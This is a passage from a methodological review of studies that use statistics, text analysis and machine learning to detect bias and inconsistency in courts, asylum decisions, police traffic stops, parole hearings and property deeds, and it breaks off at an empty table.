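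Ash and colleagues estimate that judges with low slant reverse women less often than men, and that judges with high slant reverse both at about the same rate. They nevertheless write that high-slant judges are more likely to reverse women than men, which their estimates do not show. The high-slant judges are too hard on women if women's decisions are better on average, but if women's and men's decisions are equally good, the low-slant judges are too hard on men. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which is true without a measure of decision quality that does not depend on reversals.

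The citation result is only marginally significant, and it weakens when the researchers exclude gender-related cases from the slant measure, account for how much each judge wrote, or drop the four circuits with doubtful random assignment. Authorship isn't random either, since a senior judge decides who writes the opinion.

Even for votes, random assignment identifies less than the equation might suggest. It can show how drawing a judge with more slant affects the votes, but not whether the slant itself is the cause, because slant isn't randomly assigned and may accompany other traits. If a hospital assigned patients to doctors by lot and found that the patients of doctors with bad handwriting recovered more slowly, it would have good evidence that drawing one of these doctors is bad for a patient. It would have little reason to think that handwriting lessons would help, since the doctors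 with bad handwriting might be the most overworked.

Likewise, this study estimates the effect of being assigned a judge with high slant. Slant itself may have no effect, and may only accompany a legal philosophy or upbringing that the listed characteristics do not capture. To test whether slant itself has an effect, the relevant sample is the 113 judges, not their 3,086 votes. Ash and colleagues accept this, and warn that they have no evidence that making judges write in less stereotyped language would change their decisions.

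### Five million Indian criminal cases

A second team, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023), studied rulings without analysing the language of judgments. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* examines whether defendants do better before a judge of their own gender or religion, using more than five million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. Indian trial courts have no juries, and plea bargains settle very few cases, so the judge's decision matters a great deal.

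Indian courts generally assign cases by rule rather than by lottery. Each combination of police station and criminal charge is assigned to a particular courtroom, and judges rotate between courtrooms every few months. Because delays make it hard to know when a case will come up, neither side can easily choose its judge. When the researchers checked, Muslim defendants were no more likely than others to get a Muslim judge, and women were no more likely than men to get a female judge.

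Their equation for gender is:

acquittal = *β*₁ × male judge + *β*₂ × male defendant + *β*₃ × (male judge and male defendant) + baseline for the court and month + baseline for the charge + error

Here *β*₁ is the difference a male judge makes for a female defendant, and *β*₁ + *β*₃ is the difference he makes for a male defendant. If judges favour their own gender, *β*₃ will be positive. In the simplest version, male judges acquitted women 0.8 percentage points less often than female judges did, and men 0.6 points less often. Calculated before rounding, *β*₃ was only 0.1 points. The results for religion were equally small. For both gender and religion, the data rule out an own-group advantage of more than 0.6 points.

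Similar studies elsewhere have commonly found advantages of 5 to 20 points. *Let My People Go*, for example, found that Arab and Jewish judges in Israel favoured suspects of their own group in bail hearings, which courts assigned at random on weekends. Ash and colleagues suggest that identity may matter less to judges in ordinary Indian cases, and that researchers elsewhere tend to abandon studies that find nothing. They estimate from nine earlier results that a small positive effect is about 3% as likely to be published as a statistically significant one. Correcting for this reduces the average effect in the literature from 0.24 to 0.05 standard deviations. The correction is rough because it relies on only nine studies from very different settings.

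There were two possible exceptions. During Ramadan, the advantage of sharing the judge's religion rose by about 2 points, though this could easily be chance. Defendants who shared a rare surname with the judge were about 3 points more likely to be acquitted. The team used surnames as a stand-in for caste, which they could not measure directly, but sharing a rare surname may also mean that the defendant and judge are related.

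### What errors in the names would do

The court records do not state anyone's religion or gender, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer both from names. It reads a name letter by letter in both directions, so it can learn that "Khan" is usually a Muslim name and "Khanna" is not. When a person checked 100 names for each characteristic, the network was right on 97%.

Random mistakes of this kind make a real bias look smaller, because each group then contains some people from the other. The effect is greater for a small group. About 14% of the defendants and 7% of the judges are Muslim. If the network classified 97% of Muslims and 97% of non-Muslims correctly, about 16% of the defendants and 30% of the judges it labelled Muslim would be non-Muslim. Together, these errors would make a true advantage of 1 point appear as about 0.6 points. The upper limit of 0.6 points for religion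 should therefore be closer to 1 point, which is still far below the effects found elsewhere. The network is probably more accurate than this for judges, because their names are usually complete.

Missing names are a bigger worry. The network could not classify 20% of defendants by religion and 26% by gender, mostly because part of the name was missing, and the researchers excluded them. If clerks record names less carefully for poor defendants without a lawyer, the study may have left out some of the people most exposed to prejudice.

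Only 27% of the records clearly show whether the case ended well or badly for the defendant, and in about half the cases the first judge did not make the final decision. Either problem could hide a bias, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only clear outcomes and when they kept only cases that the first judge decided.

A more basic limit is that the design cannot detect bias shared by all judges or bias in policing. If every judge in India, Muslim or not, convicted Muslims 10 percentage points more often than equally guilty Hindus, *β*₃ would be zero. It would also be zero if the police arrested Muslims on weaker evidence and the judges then treated everyone alike. The study is strong evidence against judges favouring defendants of their own gender or religion, but it does not show that Indian criminal justice is fair to women or Muslims.

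### Rulings and wording in Kenya

Kenyan judges seem to favour defendants from their own group. Chen, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of judicial bias*, examined 29,363 civil cases between private individuals. Defendants won about 45% of the time on average, but were about 4 percentage points more likely to win if they shared the judge's gender and about 6 points more likely if they shared the judge's ethnicity. Plaintiffs gained nothing from sharing either. The gender effect came from female judges, who ruled for female defendants more often than for male ones, while male judges showed no preference for men.

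The researchers inferred gender and ethnicity from names and, for roughly half the cases, used a text classifier to determine who had won. They argue that errors in these steps would only weaken the results. That is reasonable for the names but less so for the outcomes, because the classifier relies on the judge's own words. If judges write more kindly about losing defendants from their own group, the classifier may label some of those losses as wins, making judges appear to favor their own group when they do not. The researchers could test this by having people read a sample of the judgments and comparing the classifier's error rate for defendants who share the judge's identity with its rate for other defendants.

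In nearly 10,000 criminal appeals that Kenya's High Court decided between 2003 and 2017, judges were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to rule for an appellant of their own ethnic group. Most of the difference came from Kikuyu judges, who belong to the country's largest and politically dominant group. Judges also used more words associated with trust in judgments about appellants from their own group, by about 0.12 standard deviations, but showed no clear difference in their use of words associated with disgust. This fits favouritism towards one's own group better than hostility towards others.

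The rulings themselves can explain only a small part of the difference in trust words. A judge who allows an appeal is likely to describe the appellant's evidence as credible, but for a 4-point increase in successful appeals to produce the whole difference, successful appeals would have to contain 3 standard deviations more trust words than unsuccessful ones (0.12 ÷ 0.04), which is implausibly large. A more serious problem is that a word count does not show whom the judge trusts. "The complainant was a credible witness" counts as trust, even though it hurts the appellant.

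### Asylum judges and early predictability

The economist Daniel Chen, who co-wrote the American and Indian studies and the one on Kenyan civil cases, has also proposed using predictions to find injustice. His main example is US asylum, where applicants who are refused may face prison, torture or death. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* documents large differences in outcomes between judges across 223,469 decisions from 2016 to 2021.

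*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) distinguishes facts that ought to affect a ruling (*X*) from facts that ought not to (*W*), such as the time of day. Chen reports that asylum judges were between one and two points less likely to grant an application if they had granted the previous one, as though they expected good and bad claims to alternate. They were also 3.7 points more likely to grant asylum after a football win than after a loss, but this effect almost disappeared when the applicant had a lawyer. Random assignment makes it harder to attribute such patterns to the choice of judge, but it does not randomise everything. If court staff schedule simpler cases before lunch, judges will look more lenient then even if the time of day does not affect their decisions.

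Chen developed his second idea, early predictability, with Dunn, Sagun and colleagues in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*. If a program can predict the ruling before the judge has heard the evidence, the judge may have ignored the evidence. Chen (2018) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses* that a model classified 80% of decisions correctly with information available up to the decision date, and 78% with only what was available when the case opened. A related model by Chen and Eagel, in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, reached 82% with data up to the decision date. Judges granted about 35% of applications, so always predicting refusal would have been right about 65% of the time.

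The model used administrative records, which are unlikely to capture how convincing an applicant's testimony was. That may be why accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, and the small gain doesn't mean that hearings hardly matter.

Chen calls the underlying problem judicial indifference, but he uses the term in two senses. In the first, a judge doesn't much mind which side wins, so irrelevant things easily sway the rulings and make them harder to predict. In the second, the judge doesn't care about the circumstances of the case and rules by habit, which makes the rulings easier to predict. Either high or low predictability can therefore be a sign of indifference, and an auditor needs other evidence to interpret it.

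Chen found that judges who granted asylum very often or very rarely were the most predictable. He argues that judges in the middle were not deciding at random, because they held more hearing sessions. The first finding is largely arithmetic. If a judge refuses 95% of applicants, always guessing refusal will be right 95% of the time. The number of sessions is more informative, although complicated cases may require more sessions whatever the judge's attitude.

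Predictability can also come from applying the law consistently. For example, two courts might each have two judges and receive equal numbers of applicants from a country at war and a country at peace.

| | Applicants from the country at war | Applicants from the country at peace |
|---|---|---|
| First court, judge A | 90% granted | 90% granted |
| First court, judge B | 10% granted | 10% granted |
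| Second court, judge A | 90% granted | 10% granted |
| Second court, judge B | 90% granted | 10% granted |

Suppose a model could predict 90% of the rulings in two asylum courts on the day each case opened. In the first court, its accuracy would fall to 50% without the judge's name. In the second, it would need only the applicant's nationality. Outcomes in the first court depend heavily on which judge an applicant is assigned by chance. The second court may be following the law, since conditions in the home country are relevant to an asylum claim. Chen concedes that a war there may properly decide the outcome.

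The useful test is therefore how much a model's accuracy depends on knowing the judge. Chen reports that trends over time and the judge's characteristics accounted for most of the asylum model's predictive power, while case information, news and facts about the court accounted for about a third. This points towards the first court, but not conclusively, because trends can also reflect new laws or changes abroad. *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts*, a set of slides on the same research, reports that 40% of the wrong predictions involved Congolese applicants in one New York court, and notes the Second Congo War of 1998 to 2003. The judges there may have responded to events that the model had not learned about.

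Chen argues more broadly that machine learning may help to detect and remedy violations of due process and human rights. This is plausible for detection. If two judges in one court are randomly assigned similar Congolese applicants, and one grants 10% of applications and the other 60%, at least one is not applying the right standard. A comparison of grant rates is enough to find this. Machine learning helps when the comparison must account for many nationalities, courts and years at once, but it still cannot identify the applicants whom a judge wrongly refused.

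### Where language and rulings agree and differ

The best evidence that judges' language is linked to their rulings comes from the studies of American votes on women's rights and Kenyan criminal appeals. Chen also reports that judges' writings helped to predict how harshly they sentenced, reducing the average squared error by about 24% compared with guessing the mean.

Language and rulings don't always agree, though. Female circuit judges had about half a standard deviation less slant than male ones, but they were not clearly more likely to vote for women's rights than male judges with similar slant and other characteristics. The sentiment scores described earlier, calculated from the same courts' opinions, made all-male panels look warmer towards women than panels with a female judge. Two measures of language can therefore give opposite impressions of the same courts, and only one of them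 can match the rulings.

Stereotyped language in an opinion may not affect the ruling. A binding precedent may leave the judge no choice, two colleagues on the panel may outvote the judge, or law clerks may have drafted the opinion. Sometimes the stereotype helps a woman, as when a judge gives a mother custody because he thinks women are natural carers. A language tool would rightly flag that judgment, but a study of outcomes would count it as a win for her.

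Unequal rulings can also leave little trace in the text. Many decisions depend on which witness the judge believes, and a judge who favours one side can give a neutral reason for believing it. An earlier paper on Kenya, *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender?*, found that judgments were shorter on average, and less likely to be cited later, when the winning defendant shared the judge's gender or ethnicity. If favouritism caused some of those wins, a tool that searches for biased passages would have less text to search in the cases where it was needed.

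## Predicting rulings from case documents

If a program can predict how a court will rule, researchers can examine which parts of the case file it relies on and perhaps learn what drives the rulings. Chen's asylum studies did this with administrative records. Most researchers use the text of published judgments instead, because it is easy to obtain. But judges write that text after deciding the case, so it is hard to tell whether the program has found what caused the ruling or only wording that reflects it.

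### Facts and law in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights is a popular subject for this research because it publishes its judgments online in a fixed layout. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The Court had found a violation in half of them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

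The researchers removed the section announcing the result, counted the most frequent words and short phrases in the rest, and also grouped these into topics. They trained a simple classifier that gives each phrase or topic a weight for or against a violation and adds up the weights. Its average accuracy was 79% when it used the topics and the section on the circumstances of the case.

Predictions based only on the circumstances of the case were 76% accurate, compared with 62% for those based on the section on the law. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules.

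The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 360 of the 584 cases had no section on the law for the classifier to use. Aletras and colleagues explain that the Court had declared those cases inadmissible, which counted as finding no violation. But this cannot explain all 360, because only 292 cases in the balanced set ended without a violation. At least 68 cases with a violation must also have lacked the section, perhaps because the program that divided up the judgments failed to find it.

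Even with complete texts, accurate prediction from facts would not show that the law matters little. Suppose a court always finds a violation when a prison gives each inmate less than three square metres. A model could predict these rulings from the space per inmate, even though the judges were applying a legal rule every time. Some patterns in the Strasbourg study were similar. For example, the classifier linked long prison sentences with findings of no violation, as a lawyer would expect from the Court's case law.

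The sample is also unusual because most applications never reach a judgment. In 2015 the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications. Aletras and colleagues point out that the law may be unusually unclear in the cases that do reach a judgment, which would leave judges to decide them on the facts.

### Facts written after the decision

The most serious objection is that a model trained on a judge's account of the facts also receives some of the judge's conclusions. As Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, each side begins with its own account and changes it in response to the other's. Witnesses may say something different in court from what they said before. The judge decides whom to believe, leaves out whatever does not matter under the relevant legal rule, and writes up the rest to explain the decision.

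Aletras and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that the Strasbourg court seldom establishes facts itself, relies mostly on what national courts have found, and describes facts that the parties rarely dispute. This defence is reasonable for Strasbourg, but it would not work for a trial court, where the facts are often the main thing in dispute.

Using the judge's account of the facts to predict the ruling inflates accuracy, and it can also hide prejudice from an auditor. The more a prejudice shapes that account, the less unusual the ruling will seem. In *JH v MF*, for example, the trial judge wrote that the mother "did nothing physically to stop the father". A model that received this sentence as a fact would probably predict that she would lose, so the ruling would look normal.

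*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) distinguishes three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment that states it. Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting finished judgments by their result, as Aletras and colleagues did. Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision using only information that existed before the court made it.

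Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 with data suitable for forecasting, of which 7 used text. Some papers in the field report accuracies of 98% or 99%, but only one of those 7 exceeded 70%. One study reached 67% using plaintiffs' claims, and another reached 61% using complaints.

### The same cases before and after judgment

Those studies cover different courts, so their scores are not directly comparable. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021). They predicted the outcomes of the same Strasbourg cases once from the facts section of the final judgment and once from the "communicated case", a summary of the applicant's complaint with questions for the government, which the Court often publishes years before it rules.

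They trained three models on earlier cases and tested them on later ones. One was a simple classifier based on words and phrases, and the other two were versions of BERT. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of violations in each test set.

| Year of ruling | Accuracy with facts from the judgment | Accuracy with the earlier document | Always guessing "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
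| 2018 | 78–87% | 66–68% | 60% |
| 2019 | 79–92% | 61–67% | 58% |
| 2020 | 56–62% | 60–65% | 67% |

In 2018, the model that did best with the facts from the judgments scored 21 points lower with the earlier document, and in 2019 the best model scored 27 points lower. The BERT models were much better than the simple classifier at sorting finished judgments, but no better at forecasting.

Part of the drop probably comes from missing information, because the earlier document gives only the applicant's side. Length does not explain the drop, since the simple classifier did about as well as before when the researchers shortened the judgments' facts to match the earlier documents. Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. That is likely, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of hearing the government's side, so the drop overstates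 how much the models gained from hindsight.

The 2020 results suggest that such a model may not stay accurate for several years. All three models' forecasts were less accurate than always guessing "violation", although this comparison is a little harsh because the models had trained on equal numbers of both outcomes. The researchers checked the length, vocabulary and countries of the 2020 cases and found no explanation.

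### Shortcuts in employment judgments

A model takes a shortcut when it gets the right answer from a clue unrelated to the task it is supposed to learn. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured such shortcuts in 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages.

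The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both written by LLMs, and predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. An LLM also extracted the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert identified those of the 1,128 test claims by reading the full judgments.

Two law PhD students made predictions from the same summaries and marked those that gave away the result. The prompt for the summaries was designed to leave out the outcomes, but at least one student found a giveaway in 26% of the test claims. Most of the models did better on those claims than on the rest.

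The best classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases. An LLM picked out 200 of them that seemed to reveal the outcome, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend", and the researchers tested the classifier with and without these. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, given here out of 100.

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
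| All 5,000 in training, but not the 200 giveaways in testing | 60.9 |
| All except the 200 giveaways, in training and testing | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |

Predictions from the 200 phrases alone scored higher than those of the law students, who scored about 51. Yet removing the phrases lowered the classifier's score by only 1.4 points, or 0.7 if it was trained without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when available but also find other useful information, so researchers can still work with published judgments if they check them for phrases that reveal the ruling.

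The small drop does not prove that little of the outcome leaked into the text. Removing "claimant failed to" may leave overlapping phrases such as "failed to prove", and no list of phrases can correct for a judge's choice of which facts to mention. The list is also rough, since a law professor who independently assessed 30 of the phrases agreed with the LLM on only 53% of them.

Some of the 200 phrases may also be legitimate evidence. "Unauthorised deduction from", which pointed towards a win, could identify a claim for unpaid wages. If such claims usually succeed, a model that uses the phrase has learned something useful to a lawyer. The score of 56.1 may therefore overstate the role of shortcuts, while the drop of 0.7 probably understates it.

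### Forecasts from the court file

Researchers can avoid much of this problem if they have the documents the parties filed before the ruling. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), Lera, Firouzi and colleagues obtained 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 American civil cases. After each filing, their model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement.

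The model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% for about one filing in twenty, and it was right on 95% to 97% of these. Those it got wrong would number roughly 200 to 360 of the 143,444 filings in the test set, some of them from the same case, which is few enough for an auditor to read. A surprising result might be due to a judge's error, but it might equally be due to a witness who changed his story or a document that nobody had disclosed.

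The results of the most similar earlier cases were the strongest predictors. Information about the judge and the law firms added little once the model had these results and the rest of the record. The earlier results already include the judges' influence, so this does not show that judges are interchangeable. Lera and colleagues also cannot tell whether the law leaves the hard cases open or the parties know things that are not in the file.

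### Are damages consistent?

When the Strasbourg court finds a violation, it can award money for suffering and humiliation. It has no published formula for the amount, so an auditor might ask whether victims of similar violations receive similar sums. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 14,575 judgments for testing how well models predict these awards.

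The best model, which combined many decision trees, had an average error of €9,881. Always guessing the median award from the training cases gave an average error of €11,006, only about 11% higher. The LLMs tested, including GPT-5.4, did worse than the best model. Newer LLMs may do better, though their training data may also include the published awards.

All the methods had trouble predicting very high awards and cases where the Court awarded nothing, which made up about a third of the test set. One likely reason is that the models did not receive the applicants' claims for compensation, and an applicant who asks for nothing normally gets nothing.

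These errors are too large for checking individual awards. Half of the best model's errors were larger than €2,315, so an award €2,000 below its prediction does not suggest that the Court treated the applicant unfairly. The poor predictions do not show that the Court is inconsistent either, since it may be responding to details that the models missed. The best model was better at ranking cases from low to high awards, with a correlation of 0.53 between the predicted and actual order. An auditor could use the ranking to find pairs of similar cases with very different awards, and then read both judgments.

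Pu and colleagues withheld the Court's reasoning on compensation from the models, but the models still used the facts section of the finished judgment. If the judges described an ordeal more vividly because they had decided to award more, the award would look better justified than it was.

### Pointing court watchers to unusual hearings

Many American cities have court-watching programmes, in which volunteers sit in on hearings and report on matters such as bail and whether defendants have lawyers. The volunteers can attend only a small share of hearings. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) proposed a model that could help them decide where to look.

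The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and LLMs. Rosen and Culotta trained it on 2,533 criminal cases from an unnamed mid-sized American city. It uses the clerks' notes, the charges, the defendant's record and other details to predict what will happen at the next hearing, choosing from 20 events such as setting bond or entering a guilty plea. Its F1 score was 0.57, compared with 0.18 for random guesses based on how common each event was. Both methods received the number of events to predict at each hearing, which nobody would know in practice, so the score is somewhat inflated. An older type of network did about equally well.

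The model is most useful when it assigns a high probability to a wrong prediction. In one domestic-violence case, it gave a 99.5% probability that the court would issue an order at the first hearing for the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court made no such order. The clerk noted that nobody had given the court any information about the victim. In another case, the model gave a probability of 97%, but the defendant had never been brought from jail to the courtroom.

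Both flags uncovered failures that could put a victim in danger, and neither failure was clearly the judge's fault. A court watcher could use a series of such cases to press the police or the sheriff's office for changes. But these are two selected examples, and Rosen and Culotta do not report how many of the model's confident errors led to anything worth investigating. Court watchers would need that figure to decide whether checking the model's flags is worth their time.

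Rosen and Culotta also changed one detail of a case at a time. The predicted probabilities shifted by an average of 0.32 percentage points when they changed the number of earlier cases against the defendant, 0.17 when they changed age and 0.09 when they changed race. This is weak evidence that the court treats defendants of different races alike. If the police arrest Black residents more readily, the disparity will already be in their criminal records, which the researchers left unchanged when they changed the defendant's race. Rosen and Culotta warn that the result does not establish that the model works equally well for different groups.

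### What an auditor can conclude from a prediction

To check whether two courts rule consistently, an auditor could train a model on the rulings of one and apply it to the files of the other, provided they hear similar cases under the same law. If the model predicts that the first court would have granted 60% of the second court's applications, and the second court granted 30%, the auditor has a reason to compare the two courts. The auditor could start by reading the cases where the prediction and the actual ruling differ most.

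A disagreement between a model's prediction and a ruling cannot alone show that the ruling was wrong or that the court breached anyone's rights. A judge may depart from the usual result because the evidence was unusual, and the model may not have had that evidence. Deciding whether there was a breach requires applying the law to the facts, including any the judge left out.

A ruling that matches the model's prediction can still be biased, because a model trained on a biased court's rulings will reproduce the bias in its predictions. Suppose ten judges hear equal numbers of similar cases in which a woman reported violence only after leaving her partner. Nine of them always refuse her a protective order because they assume that a real victim would have reported it sooner. The tenth examines the medical records and grants the order. A model trained on these rulings will predict a refusal every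 time and be right in 90% of the cases. All the rulings it flags as unusual will be the tenth judge's. An auditor would have to read some of the correctly predicted cases to discover the other nine judges' assumption.

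## Text analysis of police, parole boards, legislation and human-rights reports

Police officers write down very little of what is said during a traffic stop, so researchers who wanted to know how officers talk to people used to ride along in the patrol car or rely on drivers' memories. *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) instead used transcripts of body-camera footage from 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California, in April 2014. Of these stops, 682 were of Black drivers and 299 were of white drivers.

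### From ratings of respect to a score

Seventy people read a sample of 414 remarks by officers, each shown with the driver's preceding words. They rated how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was on four-point scales. At least ten people rated each remark, and none of them knew the driver's race. Remarks to Black drivers scored 0.23 points lower for respect and 0.26 points lower for impartiality.

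The five ratings were correlated, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with a few uncorrelated ones. Two components accounted for 93% of the variation. One, which they called Respect, mainly combined the ratings for impartial, respectful, friendly and polite. The other, Formality, consisted mostly of the rating for formal.

A program then counted features of each remark, such as apologies, reassurance ("no problem"), formal titles ("sir") and informal ones ("bro"). A regression gave each feature a weight:

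respect = *a* + *w*₁ × apologies + *w*₂ × reassurances + *w*₃ × informal titles + …

The counts are on a logarithmic scale, and features that raters disliked, such as informal titles, have negative weights. The model explained only about 26% of the variation in the average ratings, but its typical error (0.840) was about the same as that of one human rater compared with the others (0.842). These figures come from the remarks used to build the model, so it may do worse on new ones. The score for a single remark is rough, but over thousands of remarks the errors largely cancel out, provided they don't depend on the driver's race.

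### The gap between Black and white drivers

Voigt and colleagues scored all 36,738 usable remarks. Remarks to white drivers scored 0.05 higher on Respect on a standardised scale (margin of error 0.03 to 0.08), while Formality did not differ by race. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. In absolute terms, about 13% of remarks to white drivers and 9% of remarks to Black drivers were in the most respectful tenth, assuming the remarks were divided between the two groups in the same proportion as the stops.

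The main comparison accounted for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. In further checks on most of the stops, the researchers added the local crime rate, the density of businesses and the severity of the offence, as rated by Oakland officers. They also repeated the analysis on the 781 stops without a search or an arrest. The gap remained in all of these analyses. The differences among the 90 officers who had stopped drivers of both races followed a roughly normal curve, so the gap did not come from a few extreme officers.

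Some of these controls may hide unequal treatment. If officers search Black drivers more readily and speak more coldly during searches, comparing only stops with the same outcome removes part of the disparity the auditor wants to measure.

The drivers' own behaviour could also explain some of the gap, but Voigt and colleagues point out that the raters had seen the driver's preceding words, and that the gap already existed in the first 5% of the interaction, before most drivers had said much. This is good evidence that the conversation was not the only cause. Something that happened before the officer reached the window, such as the driver taking a long time to pull over, could still have contributed, and the researchers say the causes are unclear.

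Stanford's *Body-Worn Camera Research* lists later studies by members of the same group. They found racial differences in officers' tone of voice, which a transcript does not record. In a separate study of nearly 600 stops, an officer's first words helped predict whether the stop would end in a handcuffing, search or arrest. An officer who has already decided to search a car may talk differently from the start, so changing the first words might not change the outcome.

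### Training based on the footage

The Oakland police based part of a four-hour training course on the 2017 results. Officers learned to greet the driver, state the reason for the stop early, offer reassurance, express concern for the driver's safety and use formal titles. *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training* (Camp, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training with 302 from the four weeks after. The average number of these techniques per stop rose from about 3 to 3.4.

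The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no change and 2 means that the odds of using the technique doubled.

| Technique | Odds ratio after training | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for safety | 1.81 | 1.13–2.90 |
| Reason for the stop | 1.60 | 0.98–2.60 |
| Reassurance | 1.47 | 1.02–2.13 |
| Greeting | 1.16 | 0.73–1.84 |
| Formal titles | 1.06 | 0.69–1.64 |

The department assigned training dates at random, but only 36% of officers attended on the assigned date, so the study was not a randomised trial in practice. Only 54 of the 122 officers in the sample had stops both before and after the training. When the researchers compared each officer's stops before and after the training, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. The sample was also too small to show whether the training narrowed the gap between Black and white drivers.

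The researchers measured the phrases the course had taught. An officer who insults a driver and then says "drive safe" would get credit for concern. The researchers could find out whether officers treated drivers with more respect by having people who had never heard of the course rate whole stops from before and after it.

### Software that reviews officers

Police departments now buy software that scores their body-camera footage, and researchers have run randomised trials of it. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a six-month trial of the product Truleo in two Arizona departments. Officers under review received more "high professionalism" ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their use of force fell significantly in one department. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on trials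 in two large agencies. Substandard conduct became less common in the agency under a consent decree (a court-supervised reform agreement), and highly professional conduct became more common in the other.

One of the two was apparently Aurora, Colorado. The Denver Post reported a 57% fall in profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language among 220 officers there, months after the city let its $250,000 contract for Truleo lapse.

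In the Arizona trial, Truleo both reviewed the officers and produced the professionalism ratings, so officers could have raised their ratings by learning which phrases scored well. The fall in the use of force is more persuasive because it does not depend on how the software scores language. However, the result for both departments combined was sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes.

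*Artificial intelligence in police research* compared another product, TrustStat, with trained human coders on the same footage from Virginia Beach. Officers who repeated commands got lower respect scores from the software (correlation −0.38). Human-coded empathy had a correlation of only 0.22 with the same score. Both methods suggested that de-escalation training had improved officers' communication, but on different measures. The human coders found fewer repeated commands, and TrustStat found more respect and calm.

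Polis Solutions makes TrustStat and also sold the training. It refused to explain how the program calculates its scores, citing trade secrets, so nobody outside the company can check whether the software gives higher scores to the style of speech the company teaches.

### Whose idea of respect?

Some Oakland officers said after the training that they used words like "bro" to build rapport with Black drivers. The raters in the 2017 study had considered informal titles disrespectful. Whether "bro" is respectful may depend on the people in the conversation, and a model with one weight for the word cannot represent that.

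In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026), Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues tried to model the disagreement. Their team at the University of Southern California (USC) had access to footage of about 1,000 stops by the Los Angeles police. The USC Everyday Respect Project's *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025) reports 13,000 hours of human annotation. People with police experience, people who had been arrested or imprisoned, and other residents rated a subset of the stops, scoring how much respect the officer and the driver showed from 1 to 5 and explaining their ratings.

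The rater's group significantly predicted the ratings, while age, gender and race did not. For example, raters with police experience gave drivers an average of 3.97, compared with 3.65 from residents in neither of the other groups. Golazizian and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model to predict how a particular rater would score a stop and why.

Only five of the 27 raters had police experience, and only two had been arrested or imprisoned. Two people cannot represent everyone in Los Angeles with a criminal record, and differences between their ratings and the others' may reflect personal habits. The model predicted this pair's ratings of officers most accurately, with an average error of 0.35 points, compared with about 0.70 for raters with police experience. That may be because it had only two people's habits to learn. Keeping the groups' ratings separate is still better than averaging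 everyone into one "correct" answer, because an auditor can see whether a finding depends on who did the rating.

### Parole hearings in California

At a parole hearing, the board questions the prisoner and then gives its reasons, so the transcript records both the evidence and the decision. In *The Recon Approach* (2021), Kristen Bell, Jenny Hong and colleagues proposed two uses for about 35,000 California transcripts. Researchers could look for patterns across the system, such as an effect of race or type of lawyer. They could also identify parole denials that looked unusual given the facts, so that a person could reconsider them.

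Both uses require a program that can extract facts such as the prisoner's disciplinary record, education and plans for work after release. This is difficult because the transcripts are long and a relevant fact may emerge only over several questions and answers. In *Learning from Limited Labels for Long Legal Dialogue* (2021), Hong, Derek Chong and Christopher Manning used hand-written rules to pick out the passages likely to contain a fact, then a neural network to extract the fact from them. On four test facts, this raised F1 scores from 0.41–0.63 to 0.83–0.89.

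Extracting more factors does not always make the comparison fairer. California's board often refuses parole because a prisoner lacks "insight" into the crime. If commissioners see insight more readily in white prisoners, a study that treats insight as a fact about the prisoner will make the refusals look justified. A disciplinary record is safer to use because it existed before the hearing, although guards may have written it unfairly.

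### Racial covenants in property deeds

Software works much better when the discriminatory text is explicit. Many old American property deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. The Supreme Court made these covenants unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records, and in 2021 California ordered its counties to find and redact them. Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small LLM that anyone can download, to search for them in 5.2 million pages of Santa Clara County's 24 million property records.

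| Method | Precision on test pages | Sensitivity on test pages |
|---|---|---|
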